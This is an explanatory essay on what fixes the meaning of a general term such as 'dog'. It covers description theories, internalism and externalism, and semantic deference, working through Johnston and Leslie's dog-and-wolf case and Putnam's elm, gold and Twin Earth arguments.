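# What fixes the meaning of a word: a speaker's ways of recognising things or deference to experts, and the dog and wolf case

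## Words, what they apply to, and how we tell

Philosophers of language ask what gives a word its meaning. For a general term such as "dog", which applies to many things instead of naming one, they ask which facts determine which animals the word applies to. Some of these facts may be about the speaker's mind, including the signs the speaker uses to recognise dogs. Others may be about the animals themselves, the history of the word, or the knowledge of people whose correction the speaker would accept.

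A walker sees a wolf at the edge of a wood and says, "There's a dog." She is mistaken if her word "dog" applies only to dogs, but what she said is true if it applies to a wider class of animals that includes wolves. Which it is depends on what fixes the meaning of her word, and neither the remark itself nor how carefully she looked can settle that. The philosophers Mark Johnston and Sarah-Jane Leslie have described two speakers who tell dogs by exactly the same signs and who, they argue, still mean different things by "dog". To see how this is possible, we have to separate what a word applies to from how people tell that it applies.

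### Extension, reference and meaning

The extension of a general term is the set of things that the term is true of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gives this customary definition in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). A thing belongs to the extension whether or not anyone recognises it, so a stray dog that no one ever sees is still in the extension of "dog".

Putnam adds that this definition simplifies a good deal. A mathematical set either contains a thing or does not, but ordinary words have borderline cases, and it is unclear where those cases begin. His example is "tree"; for "dog", a borderline case would be the pup of a dog and a wolf. He suggests that an accurate treatment would need something like fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. Words can also have several senses. "Rabbit" can mean an animal or a coward, and "dog" an animal or a contemptible man, so strictly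 speaking only a word taken in one of its senses has an extension. The usual solution is to treat each sense as a separate word with an invisible subscript, but this requires senses to be fixed and neatly countable, and Putnam doubts that they are.

Neither complication explains the case of the walker and the wolf. The animal is a full-blooded wolf, not a borderline case, and the walker plainly has the animal sense of "dog" in mind. The remaining question is which animals that sense applies to.

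Extension matters because truth depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) describes a theory of reference as one that pairs each expression with its contribution to the truth or falsity of sentences. A name contributes the individual it stands for. A phrase such as "is a dog" contributes a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule, that takes an object and returns either "true" or "false". The walker's phrase could contribute either of two such functions. Both return "true" for every spaniel and "false" for every cat, but for a wolf the narrow one returns "false" and the wide one "true". A speaker who never comes across a wolf may never apply the word to an animal on which the functions differ. Even so, if wolves live unnoticed in a forest, the truth of her sentence "There are no dogs in this forest" may depend on which function her phrase contributes.

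Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it is about. The name "Rex" refers to one animal, while "dog" refers to a kind, whose members make up the word's extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference lists proper names and natural-kind terms (words for kinds of thing found in nature) among the words that arguably refer. Some writers use "reference" and "extension" interchangeably, but keeping them apart lets us ask both which kind "dog" is about and which animals belong to that kind.

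Meaning is harder to define, since it cannot simply be the extension. Putnam repeats the stock example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every animal with one organ has the other, the two phrases have the same extension, yet they obviously differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that John may believe that all creatures with hearts have hearts but have no opinion about whether they have kidneys.

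That something is traditionally called the term's "intension" or, more loosely, the concept that goes with the term. On the traditional view, two terms may have the same extension but different intensions, while terms with the same intension always have the same extension. In this sense, a term's meaning is whatever determines its extension, and so determines what it contributes to the truth of sentences. If the walker's "dog" covers wolves and her neighbour's does not, their words differ in meaning, no matter how similar the two people's habits are.

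### Ways of telling

People usually call something a dog without consulting a definition. They go by its muzzle, wagging tail, bark or smell, the lead in somebody's hand, or the knowledge that its mother was a dog. Each of these is a recognitional heuristic, a rule of thumb for telling whether a term applies.

A collar is one of the better signs that an animal is a dog. In most towns, an animal of roughly the right size with a collar is almost certainly a dog. But biologists fit some wolves with radio collars, and many stray dogs have no collar, so someone who relies on collars can mistake a wolf for a dog or fail to recognise a dog.

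How often a way of recognising dogs fails depends on the surroundings. In a town with 1,000 dogs, where 900 of them and no other animals wear collars, the rule "if it has a collar, it is a dog" would never be wrong, though it wouldn't help anyone recognise the other 100. In a nature reserve that is closed to dogs and where researchers have put collars on 40 wolves, the same rule would be wrong about every collared animal. The word "dog" has the same extension in both places, but a collar is good evidence that an animal is a dog only in the town.

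Even a sign that never fails need not be a definition. If every dog wore a collar and nothing else did, a dog that then slipped its collar would still be a dog. As with hearts and kidneys, two conditions can pick out exactly the same animals now but different ones if circumstances change. A definition has to state what it takes to be a dog, so it has to give the right answer even for animals nobody has met and situations that never arise.

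A collar is evidence that an animal is a dog, but hardly anyone would take it as part of the definition. The distinction between evidence and definition is less obvious with looks, behaviour or parentage, and some philosophers have deliberately treated the two as one. Putnam mentions Rudolf Carnap and others who held the verifiability theory of meaning, on which the meaning of a statement lies in how one would check it. They thought the concept associated with a term provided, at least ideally, a way of recognising whether any given thing falls in the term's extension. If they were right, a sufficiently good way of telling dogs from other animals would be the meaning of "dog". Otherwise, the walker's heuristics might guide her use of the word without settling what it applies to.

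### The description theory

The description theory is the most familiar form of the idea that speakers carry the meaning of a word with them. It holds that a speaker grasps a description, and the word applies to whatever fits it. *Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam 1970) sets out the version for general terms using the word "lemon". On this version, the meaning of "lemon" is a list of properties. For each property, the statement that lemons have it is analytic, that is, true by virtue of meaning alone. It is also analytic that anything with all the properties is a lemon.

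According to the theory, a speaker associates the word "dog" with certain properties, perhaps those of being a four-legged, furry, barking animal that people keep as a companion. The word then applies to whichever animals have these properties, including those the speaker will never encounter. She does not need to have listed the animals or be able to inspect each one, because the facts about the animals determine which of them have the properties.

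Strictly read, a list of this kind would exclude a dog that has lost a leg. Some versions allow a looser fit. Cohnitz and Haukioja describe one for proper names in *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, citing the philosopher John Searle. On this version, a name refers to the object that uniquely or best satisfies the description, or bundle of descriptions, that the speaker associates with it. Because the object can simply be the best match, it may fall short in some respects. A similar allowance for general terms would include the three-legged dog, but it would leave somewhat vague how close the fit must be.

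On the description theory, whether the walker's remark was true depends on her description. If it is "shaggy four-legged animal with a long muzzle and pricked ears", the wolf fits and her remark was true. If it also includes "of a kind that people have bred to live with them", the wolf does not fit and her remark was false, although she could not have discovered this from the path. The description theory therefore differs slightly from the view that recognitional heuristics fix meaning, because a description may include conditions that the speaker understands but cannot check on the spot.

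Putnam traces the model of meaning as a list of properties back to medieval discussion, which he says centred on the term "God". Medieval thinkers believed they could define the term by listing perfections such as goodness, power and omniscience, and the model outlasted the theology. Later philosophers disagreed about what sort of thing a meaning is. Many took concepts to be mental. The German logician Gottlob Frege, and later Carnap, objected that different people can grasp the same meaning at different times, and concluded that meanings must be abstract objects rather than private ideas. But they still held that grasping a meaning is something an individual mind does.

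According to Putnam, all of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that knowing the meaning of a term is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, which can be a memory or disposition as well as a conscious thought. The second is that the meaning of a term determines its extension. He takes the first to be about narrow states, which require nothing to exist except the subject. Jealousy in the ordinary sense is not narrow, because it requires the rival to exist. Together, the assumptions imply that a speaker's narrow psychological state fixes the extension of her words. Putnam argues that nothing could satisfy both.

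### Internalism and externalism

The description theory is an account of how a word like "dog" gets its meaning, not of what the word means. Philosophers call the study of which facts give words their meanings metasemantics, and they distinguish it from semantics, which describes the meanings themselves.

Semantics describes what words mean, and metasemantics explains what gives them those meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant community. She may record which actions count as polite or rude, which resembles semantics. She may also ask what about these people makes one set of rules, rather than another, their etiquette, which resembles metasemantics. Gross's *(Descriptive) Externalism in semantics* draws the same distinction using the German word "Hund". The claim that "Hund" means dog is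 semantic, while the claim that it does so because of a convention among Germans, made up of their attitudes and expectations towards one another, is metasemantic.

Gross distinguishes the metasemantic question of what makes "Hund" mean what it does now from the historical question of what caused it to acquire that meaning over the centuries. The history may or may not form part of the answer to the metasemantic question. He compares a water molecule, which is what it is because of the relations among its hydrogen and oxygen atoms, however those atoms came together.

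Internalism and externalism are rival answers to this metasemantic question. Cohnitz and Haukioja state them in terms of reference. Internalism holds that a speaker's individual psychological states determine the reference of every expression she uses. Externalism holds that factors independent of those states help to determine the reference of at least some expressions. An externalist about "dog" can therefore accept that the speaker's state of mind helps to determine what "dog" refers to, and that a description fixes the reference of "bachelor".

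The description theory usually counts as internalist because the speaker's mind sets the condition that a thing must meet for a word to apply to it. This is compatible with the fact that whether a wolf meets the speaker's condition for "dog" depends on what the wolf is like, not on what the speaker thinks about it.

Externalists have proposed several outside factors. Cohnitz and Haukioja associate Saul Kripke with chains of use that lead back to a word's introduction, Putnam with the underlying natures of kinds, and Tyler Burge with the superior competence of experts. Kallestrup extends externalism from words to thoughts, arguing that the environment also helps fix the content of the beliefs people express with the words. If so, the question about the walker concerns what she believed when she saw the wolf as well as what she said.

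Gross distinguishes the two positions by considering two people whose brains are physically identical. A typical externalist allows that the same word could have different semantic properties for each of them because their surroundings differ, while a typical internalist denies this. Gross also notes that the same labels are used in another dispute, over whether linguists should describe relations between words and the world at all, or only relations between words and other structures in the mind. A person may be an externalist in one dispute and an internalist in the other.

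### Deference

Other people are the outside factor that bears most directly on the walker. Deference is a speaker's disposition to accept correction of her use of a word from people she treats as authoritative. She may have this disposition without ever showing it. Two people could apply "dog" to the same animals all their lives and differ only in what they would do if a zoologist contradicted them.

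Accepting correction can amount to two different things. One is semantic deference, which settles what the speaker's word means. Suppose a man tells a colleague that his sister has bought a lurcher. He got the word from his sister and could not tell a lurcher from a greyhound. When a breeder explains that a lurcher is a cross between a greyhound or similar hound and a dog of another type, the man accepts this as what he had been saying all along, rather than protesting that he used the word in his own sense. Thuns, in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, characterises semantic deference by saying that how other speakers would understand or use a word may determine what it means when this speaker uses it.

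Suppose instead that two friends see an animal on a distant hillside. One thinks it is a sheep. The other, who has binoculars, says it is a dog, and the first friend believes him. Both already mean the same thing by "dog", and the friend with the binoculars just has a better view. This is epistemic deference, which means believing someone else on a question of fact when the meaning of the word is already settled.

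If a ranger tells a walker that the animal she called a "dog" is a wolf, and she takes the remark back, she may be trusting the ranger's skill at recognising animals, or she may be letting people such as the ranger decide which animals the word "dog" applies to. She could apologise in the same words in either case, so her reply may not show which she is doing.

Semantic deference also depends on both the speaker's readiness to defer, which is part of her psychology, and what the experts know, which is outside it. Cohnitz and Haukioja use "meta-internalism" for the view that a speaker's psychological states determine how her word refers, including whether outside factors help fix its reference. A meta-internalist can thus hold that experts fix the reference of the walker's "dog", provided that something in her own mind gives them that role.

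De Brabanter and Leclercq (2022) distinguish deference to a community's common usage, deference to the definitions current experts give, and deference ultimately to the true nature of the thing, in which experts are trusted only as the people most likely to discover that nature. These could give different results for "dog". Ordinary usage might be loose about wolf-like animals where a zoological definition was strict, and a speaker who deferred to the true nature of dogs would expect zoologists to revise their definition if it turned out to misdescribe the animals.

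Speakers can also disagree about deference itself. In *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, De Brabanter and Leclercq call a disagreement lower-order when the parties agree on the kind of deference that suits a word but not on the exact source of its meaning. For example, two people might both defer to experts on "dog", one to breeders and the other to geneticists. A disagreement is higher-order when the parties don't even agree on the suitable kind of deference. Johnston and Leslie's two speakers come closer to this, since only one of them accepts correction from experts.

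## The dog and wolf case, step by step

The Princeton philosophers Mark Johnston and Sarah-Jane Leslie have presented the dog and wolf case in two forms. In their paper *Concepts, Analysis, Generics and the Canberra Plan* (2012), ordinary ways of telling dogs from other animals turn out to fit two different extensions of "dog". Their chapter *Cognitive Psychology and the Metaphysics of Meaning*, in Goldman and McLaughlin's *Metaphysics and Cognitive Science* (2019), compares two speakers.

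The Canberra Plan, the target in the earlier title, is a way of doing philosophy named after the Australian capital, where its leading defender Frank Jackson taught. Someone who wants to know what belief or colour is, for example, first collects what competent speakers implicitly take to be true of it, and then looks for whatever in the world fits best. The plan depends on competent speakers having some grasp of the conditions under which a word applies, even if they could not put it into words. If they have only rules of thumb for recognising things, there may be no such conditions in their heads to collect.

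### Three criteria and two extensions

The 2012 version starts from three rough, everyday criteria for being a dog, which compare an animal's looks, smell and parentage with those of the animals "we call 'dogs'". Johnston and Leslie point out that these criteria fit both the set of all dogs (the narrow extension) and the set of all dogs and grey wolves (the wide extension). This is underdetermination, meaning that the facts about how people recognise dogs do not determine which of the two extensions the word has.

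A test of looks cannot separate dogs from wolves. A German shepherd looks more like a grey wolf than like a chihuahua, so any standard of doglike appearance loose enough to include both the shepherd and the chihuahua will also include many wolves. A standard strict enough to exclude wolves will probably exclude some shepherds and huskies too. Checking an animal's parents doesn't help much, because a wolf's parents look about as doglike as the wolf does.

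Rough criteria must be able to go wrong, so a few wrong answers about wolves do not rule out the narrow extension. People who use the criteria will call some wolves "dogs", and those remarks are true only if the word covers wolves, which may seem to favour the wide extension. But if we always chose the extension that made the most remarks true, people could never be regularly mistaken. Those who often take foxes for dogs at dusk would have a word that covered foxes at dusk, and they would be right every time.

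Having a separate word "wolf", as most English speakers do, does not settle whether the narrow extension of "dog" fits better. Most English speakers also have the word "poodle", and poodles are dogs. Someone could know both "wolf" and "dog" and leave it open whether a wolf is a kind of dog. If she has learned from a zoo sign or a children's book that wolves are not dogs, she is distinguishing them with other people's help, and no longer by looks, smell and parentage alone.

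### "The same sort of animal as these"

A speaker may try to do better by adding an intention. She points to the animals in her street and resolves to use "dog" for them and for every animal of the same sort. She does not have to know what makes them the same sort, since she intends the facts about the animals to determine that.

Her animals belong to many sorts at once, and her intention does not specify which level of classification counts. The German shepherd next door is also a dog, a canid (a member of the family that includes wolves and foxes), a carnivore and a mammal. Some biologists also classify it as a grey wolf, while others treat dogs as a separate species, and Johnston and Leslie classify dogs differently in their two papers. An animal can be the same sort as the German shepherd at one level and a different sort at another.

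She could make the intention more exact by choosing the narrowest sort that includes all her examples. If the animals in her street were a German shepherd, a terrier and a poodle, that sort would be dogs. But if all her neighbours kept German shepherds, the rule would restrict "dog" to German shepherds, and she would be wrong to call a poodle a dog when she first met one. And if one neighbour secretly kept a tame wolf, "dog" would apply to all wolves too. It is hard to believe that the extension of a person's word depends this closely on which animals lived nearby when she learned it.

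Adding examples of what she does not mean also helps only partly. If she points to a cat and a fox and says "not that sort", she shows that her word doesn't cover all carnivores or all canids. To exclude wolves, she has to point to a wolf and know that it is a different sort of animal from her dogs. She can't tell this by looks, smell and parentage if the wolf passes those tests. She could intend to draw the line wherever zoologists draw it. That would probably work, but it relies on deference to experts, which was not among her criteria.

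Since the criteria don't settle whether "dog" applies to wolves, either something else does or the word has no definite extension where wolves are concerned. People who have called a wolf a dog usually take it back when they learn what it was, and they regard the earlier remark as a mistake, which favours the first possibility. According to Johnston and Leslie, anyone who thinks the criteria fix the extension is treating heuristics as application conditions, mistaking the signs by which people recognise dogs for what it takes to be a dog.

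### Two speakers with the same criteria

The 2019 chapter adds a difference in deference. Ms. Self-Sufficient (Ms. S) and Mr. Go-Along-to-Get-Along (Mr. G) apply "dog" by the same criteria, so they give the same answer when shown the same animal in the same light. But only Mr. G is disposed to accept correction from experts about his use of the word.

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Ms. S and Mr. G use the same heuristics for "dog".
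2. Some grey wolves satisfy those heuristics.
3. Ms. S accepts no correction from experts, so nothing excludes those wolves from the extension of her word.
4. Mr. G does accept correction from experts, and the experts count no wolf as a dog, so the extension of his word excludes those wolves.
5. If two words differ in extension, they differ in meaning.
6. Therefore, Ms. S and Mr. G mean different things by "dog", although they use the same heuristics.
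7. Therefore, the heuristics a speaker uses do not by themselves determine what her word means.

The last step relies on the principle that if one thing completely determines another, the second can't differ unless the first does. For example, the area of a square depends only on the length of its sides, so two squares with equal sides can't have different areas. If Ms. S and Mr. G have the same heuristics but different meanings, something besides heuristics must contribute to the meaning.

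Steps 1 and 2 are part of the set-up, and step 5 follows from taking meaning as whatever determines extension, so the argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Here Johnston and Leslie say only that the two speakers "arguably" differ in what their words apply to.

Step 4 holds only if Mr. G's deference is semantic, meaning that he lets the experts settle what his word means. His nickname suggests that he agrees to avoid a quarrel. If that were all he was doing, he would change what he said aloud but still mean what he had always meant. His deference might also be merely epistemic, if he trusts the experts' eyesight as one trusts a friend with binoculars. Whether deference ever settles what a word means is disputed.

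One version of the case can fail without the other failing. Someone who rejects step 3 and thinks that Ms. S's word excludes wolves can still accept that looks, smell and parentage fit two extensions. The later version has riskier premises, but it includes something that could determine which of the two extensions her word has.

The case does not by itself establish externalism. Since a readiness to defer is part of a speaker's psychology, an internalist could accept the whole argument and count deference among the psychological facts that fix meaning. To challenge internalism, we would have to keep the heuristics and the deference the same and change the experts. If Mr. G had a double in a country where the zoologists counted wolves as dogs, the two men could be alike in every psychological respect and still differ in what they meant.

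### Counting the mistakes

This example uses invented numbers to show how the same remarks can differ in truth. Suppose Ms. S and Mr. G first walk through a suburb where they meet 100 dogs and no other animals. Their criteria are rough, so they both fail to recognise five of the dogs, perhaps hairless or oddly clipped ones. Each says "dog" 95 times and "not a dog" five times.

They then visit a park with 80 dogs and 20 doglike wolves. They recognise 76 of the dogs and miss four. Eighteen of the wolves meet their criteria, but the other two have legs that are too long. So both speakers say "dog" of the same 94 animals and "not a dog" of the same six.

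| Place | Each speaker's mistakes if "dog" covers only dogs | Each speaker's mistakes if "dog" covers dogs and grey wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb (100 dogs) | 5 | 5 |
| Park (80 dogs, 20 wolves) | 22 | 6 |

In the suburb, the choice of extension makes no difference. In the park, each speaker makes 22 mistakes under the narrow extension, by missing four dogs and calling 18 wolves dogs. Under the wide extension, each speaker makes six mistakes, by missing the same four dogs and not calling two wolves dogs.

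If Johnston and Leslie are right, Mr. G's word has the narrow extension and Ms. S's has a wider one. If hers covers all grey wolves, he made 22 mistakes in the park and she made six, although their answers were identical. Both relied on the same signs for every answer, so he is no worse at spotting animals. But when they both said "not a dog" of the two long-legged wolves, he was right and she was wrong.

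Now a ranger arrives and tells them which animals were wolves. Mr. G takes back 18 of his remarks, and Ms. S takes back none. So they behave the same way only as long as no one corrects them. According to the argument, Mr. G's 18 remarks are false even on a day when the ranger stays at home, because he would have accepted the correction if someone had offered it.

### Psi-concepts and phi-concepts

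Johnston and Leslie think that psychologists and philosophers often mean different things by "the concept of a dog". They call the cluster of heuristics a person uses to classify animals as dogs her psi-concept. Psychologists study psi-concepts when they find, for example, that people judge typical examples of a kind more easily than unusual ones. The phi-concept is the meaning that determines which animals the word "dog" applies to. As a mnemonic, psi can stand for psychology and phi for philosophy.

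In these terms, Ms. S and Mr. G share a psi-concept but have different phi-concepts. Johnston and Leslie give two other reasons for separating psi-concepts from phi-concepts, both involving people who mean the same thing but have different heuristics.

Speakers differ in the heuristics they use to recognise dogs. A blind man may know dogs by their bark, their smell and the feel of their coat, while his deaf sister goes by their shape and the way they move. Their heuristics hardly overlap. Yet if he says "There's a dog in the garden" and she says "No, there isn't", they disagree, and at most one of them is right. If each of them meant by "dog" whatever satisfied their own heuristics, they would be talking about different classes of animals, and both remarks could be true.

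The other reason is that heuristics vary over a person's life. A girl of three may go by fur and four legs, and call a goat a dog. At ten she looks at muzzles and tails, and if she becomes a vet she will look at teeth and bones too. When she says as an adult, "When I was three I thought goats were dogs", she is reporting a mistake. If her heuristics had fixed her meaning at the time, her word "dog" would have applied to goats. She would have been right to call the goat a dog, and the meaning of her word would have changed as she grew up.

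These two considerations are more familiar than the case of Ms. S and Mr. G, but a defender of heuristics has more ways to answer them. He can say that sharing a meaning requires only similar heuristics, or that the meaning lies in a common core, such as parentage, while the other signs vary. He could also say that a child who calls goats dogs has not yet learned the word. None of these replies helps with Ms. S and Mr. G, because their heuristics already agree completely. To maintain that heuristics fix meaning, he has to deny that these two speakers differ in meaning, or else count the disposition to defer as another heuristic. The second option is not very attractive, because being willing to be corrected by a zoologist doesn't help a speaker tell whether the animal on the path is a dog.

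Johnston and Leslie say that meanings register use and do not guide it. When the walker sees a muzzle and a wagging tail and says "dog", her heuristics produce the word. The phi-concept has no part in the process. It depends on the whole pattern of her use, including the corrections she would accept, roughly as a car's average speed over a journey depends on how someone drove it. The average is a real fact about the journey, but it did not cause the car's speed at any point.

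This matters for the Canberra Plan because the plan depends on people's judgements about cases, including imaginary ones. We could work back from those judgements to the conditions for being a dog if a grasp of the meaning of "dog" guided them. But if heuristics guide them, we recover only the heuristics. The walker's judgement that the animal at the edge of the wood is a dog is good evidence of how she recognises dogs, but weak evidence of what her word applies to.

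The claim is more convincing for "dog" than for some other words. A student who has just learned that a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself may use that definition to check 91. She looks for divisors, finds 7 and 13, and concludes that 91 isn't prime. A zoologist who has adopted a strict definition of "dog" may sometimes work the same way. But most people have never seen a definition of "dog" they would rely on, and they use the word without difficulty.

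### The animals "we call 'dogs'"

One difficulty is that the criteria compare an animal with those "we call 'dogs'", and it is not obvious who "we" are. If "we" are English speakers in general, including zoologists, then the criteria already depend on how the community uses the word. Suppose one criterion requires an animal's parents to be animals that we call "dogs". A wolf's parents are wolves, and the community calls them "wolves", so the wolf fails the test. Step 2 of the argument is then false, and Ms. S relies on other people for her criteria.

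The best reply is that the phrase only picks out examples. An animal then meets the criteria if it looks and smells like Rex, Bella and the other familiar animals of the neighbourhood, and if its parents did too. An animal can resemble those that people call dogs without being called a dog itself, so a wolf with doglike parents can meet the criteria, whatever anyone thinks about wolves.

Ms. S learned from other people that Rex and Bella are "dogs", but learning a word from people is different from letting them correct it afterwards. How she learned her examples may explain why she has them without being part of what makes her word mean what it does now. This distinction makes the set-up consistent, although Ms. S is not fully self-sufficient, since she relied on others to learn the word.

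### The disguised squirrel

A more serious difficulty concerns step 3. Suppose someone grooms a squirrel until it looks and smells just like a chihuahua, and its parents have had the same treatment. The squirrel satisfies all the criteria. If Ms. S's heuristics fix the extension of her word, the extension includes the squirrel, and she speaks the truth when she calls it a dog. That is hard to accept, even for Ms. S.

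The example also seems to conflict with Johnston and Leslie's own position. In 2012 they called it an error to treat heuristics as application conditions. Yet step 3 moves from the fact that Ms. S listens to nobody to the conclusion that her word covers the wolves that pass her tests. One natural explanation is that, for her, passing the tests is all it takes to be a dog.

The same problem arises with the invented numbers. On the wide extension, Ms. S made six mistakes in the park, four about dogs and two about wolves. But if her tests are the only authority, it is hard to say what makes those six answers mistakes. The extension that matches her tests exactly contains the 76 dogs and 18 wolves she accepted and leaves out the six animals she rejected. On that extension, she made no mistakes in the park or in the suburb. She could still go wrong by applying her tests carelessly, for instance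 in fog, but not by applying them correctly.

This is the basis for a charge of verificationism, the theory of meaning that Carnap held. If to be a dog in Ms. S's sense is simply to pass her tests, then the meaning of her word is her method of checking, and there is no difference between her evidence that something is a dog and her definition of "dog".

Johnston and Leslie can reply that Ms. S is one unusual speaker. Verificationism is a theory about the meaning of statements generally, and one can reject it while allowing that someone could use a word in this way. The phrase "doglike-looking" is used this way, and a well-groomed squirrel really is doglike-looking. A woman could coherently use the sound "dog" in much the same sense. The error Johnston and Leslie described in 2012 would then be treating everyone's heuristics as application conditions, when most people are more like Mr. G.

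This reply removes the contradiction, but it requires Ms. S to reject evidence from the animal itself, whereas the example includes only her refusal to be corrected by experts. If the rain washes off the dye and uncovers a bushy tail, she may well say, "I was wrong, it's a squirrel", without consulting anyone. In that case she treats her own tests as fallible, and her word does not apply to everything that passes them.

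A better defence of step 3 uses this. We can take Ms. S's use of "dog" to include what she would say as she learned more about an animal by her own efforts. She would stop calling the squirrel a dog once she saw through the disguise. But she could follow a wolf for a year, watch it raise its pups and find nothing that led her to withdraw the word, since the facts that matter to a zoologist do not matter to her. On this account, the extension of her word excludes the squirrel and includes at least some wolves, which is all the argument needs. The extension does not have to include all grey wolves or match her tests exactly.

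Since Mr. G would also change his mind about the squirrel when the rain came, the two speakers remain alike in everything except deference. But the defence assumes something about what Ms. S would say after a year with the wolf. If she came to think that it was, and always had been, a different sort of animal from Rex, she would have corrected herself without an expert, and her word might exclude wolves just as Mr. G's does. The example does not settle how she would respond, so the "arguably" is justified. Other accounts of reference give different answers about what she means.

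## The arguments of Putnam, Burge and Kripke

Long before the case of Ms. S and Mr. G, philosophers argued that two people could recognise things by the same signs and still mean different things by a word. Versions of this argument appear in Putnam's essay on meaning, Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* and Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979), with examples involving trees, metals, famous people and a pain in the thigh. The difference in meaning may come from what experts know, what the surroundings contain, how the speaker acquired the word, or how a community uses it, and these explanations do not all support the same verdict on Ms. S.

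### Elms, beeches and gold

Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. He associates both words only with a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" applies to beeches. If he points at a beech and says "That's an elm", he is as wrong as a botanist would be. The description theory has trouble explaining this, because he has the same description for both words.

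Putnam argues that "elm" and "beech" would apply to different trees even if his concepts of them differed only in the names he knows. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where people say "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. A man there is his exact double, molecule for molecule, and thinks the same thoughts in the same words, but means beech when he says "elm". Since two men in the same psychological state can mean different trees by the same word, Putnam concludes that psychological states do not settle what words apply to, and that meanings "just ain't in the head".

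The elm example is good evidence that people can refer to things they know little about. Anyone can repeat it with words such as "stoat" and "weasel". It is harder to show that no description in the speaker's mind fixes what the word refers to. A description theorist can reply that Putnam has a suitable description, "the trees that people around here call 'elms'". He and his double would share it, and it would pick out different trees because they live among different people. But this description can only pick out elms if somebody else has another way of picking them out.

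Putnam uses the example of gold to show how a speaker can rely on other people. Some members of a community wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. A wearer may care a great deal that her ring is gold without being able to check. She needs the word, but can leave the method of recognising gold to others. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares such a word to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

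Putnam hypothesises that every linguistic community divides linguistic labour for at least some of its terms. Only some speakers know the criteria for these terms, and the others depend on cooperation with them. He says that some words, such as "chair", involve no such division. "Water" had no experts either until the rise of chemistry. "Dog" seems to belong in between. People can recognise a spaniel without a zoologist's help, but many would ask a zoologist about a doglike animal in a forest.

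People rely on experts, but it takes a further step to conclude from this behaviour that the experts' criteria help fix what everyone's word applies to. Critics dispute whether this division of labour is linguistic at all. If the step is sound, Mr. G does his part in the cooperation by deferring, and Ms. S has withdrawn from it. We cannot tell from the elm example what her word means, because Putnam willingly defers to botanists about elms.

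### Stereotypes, and an entry for "wolf"

If other people help to fix a word's extension, a speaker may not need to know much, but she must know something. A man who points to a snowball and asks "Is that a tiger?" has not learned the word "tiger". Putnam thinks a speaker has to know the word's stereotype, a conventional idea of what a typical member of the kind is like. English speakers must know that tigers typically have stripes, but they don't have to know the shape of an elm leaf. Other communities could set different requirements, and Putnam imagines one where people must be able to tell elms from beeches to count as knowing the word for elms.

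A stereotype can be wrong about many members of the extension. An albino tiger has no stripes, and if all tigers lost their stripes, they would still be tigers. Some stereotypes are wrong altogether, such as the stereotype of a witch in seventeenth-century New England, which included making pacts with Satan and causing sickness. But Putnam thinks most stereotypes must be fairly accurate as far as they go, or people could hardly communicate.

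The stereotype of a wolf, an idea that competent speakers share, is therefore different from the extension of "wolf", which is a set of animals. If people stopped thinking of wolves as fierce, the stereotype would change, but no animal would enter or leave the extension. The stereotype is also not quite the same as a psi-concept, since heuristics vary from one speaker to another. For example, a blind man who recognises dogs by their bark can still know the stereotype, including what dogs look like.

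Putnam combines these elements in a four-part description of a word's meaning. It gives the word's grammatical type, its broad category, the rest of its stereotype and its extension. His own example is "water". For "wolf", with "dog" for comparison, the entries might look like this:

| Word | Syntactic markers | Semantic markers | Stereotype | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wolf" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, animal | like a large dog, usually grey; howls; hunts in packs; fierce | wolves |
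| "dog" | count noun, concrete | natural kind, animal | furry and four-legged; barks; wags its tail; lives with people | dogs |

A word's semantic markers place it in a widely used system of classification, and people find them much harder to give up than the details of the stereotype. We can easily imagine a tame, silent wolf, but to imagine that wolves are not animals, we would have to suppose something like Putnam's story that cats have always been robots controlled from Mars.

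All the columns except the last describe what an individual speaker knows. The last gives the word's extension, which for "wolf" is the set of animals itself, however we describe it. Putnam enters "H₂O" as the extension of "water" without implying that every speaker knows chemistry. A child who has never heard of species can have the same full entry for "wolf" as a zoologist.

Ms. S and Mr. G could share everything in their entries for "dog" except the extension. Putnam counts the extension as part of the meaning, so on his account they would mean different things by the word. He recognises that this is a choice, and says that the philosopher David Lewis instead took "water" to have the same meaning on two planets but a different extension on each. On that view, Ms. S and Mr. G might mean the same thing by "dog" even though the word applied to different animals for each of them. Putnam objects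 that "elm" and "beech" would then have the same meaning for him, although they name different trees.

Burge has doubts about counting trees or wolves as components of a meaning, because he connects meaning with what someone could understand, and he thinks nobody has explained how understanding could be directly connected with physical objects. He and Putnam disagree over what to call "meaning", but they agree that facts outside the speaker help determine it.

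### Twin Earth and the surroundings

In Putnam's best-known version, Twin Earth differs from Earth in the liquid that fills its rivers and seas, rather than in what people call elms, as in the example of the switched trees. The liquid looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and is called "water" there, but it has a long, complicated chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as "XYZ". He sets the case in 1750, before chemists on either planet had discovered what their "water" was made of. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have matched in every belief, feeling and thought. Even so, Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ.

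In 1750 there were no experts on either planet for the two men to defer to, so a difference in expert knowledge cannot explain the difference in extension. Putnam says one could treat later chemists as the experts, with the labour divided across time, but he does not develop this. His main explanation is that when someone points to a glass and says "This is water", she means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. It may take a long time to discover what makes something the same liquid. So Oscar would have been mistaken in 1750 if he had called a glass of XYZ "water".

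A speaker who explains "water" by pointing to a glass of liquid presupposes that the liquid is the same as most of what people around her call "water". If the glass contains gin, she does not intend her explanation to stand. Similarly, if a parent teaches a child "dog" by pointing to an animal that turns out to be a tame wolf, the lesson need not make the child's word apply to wolves.

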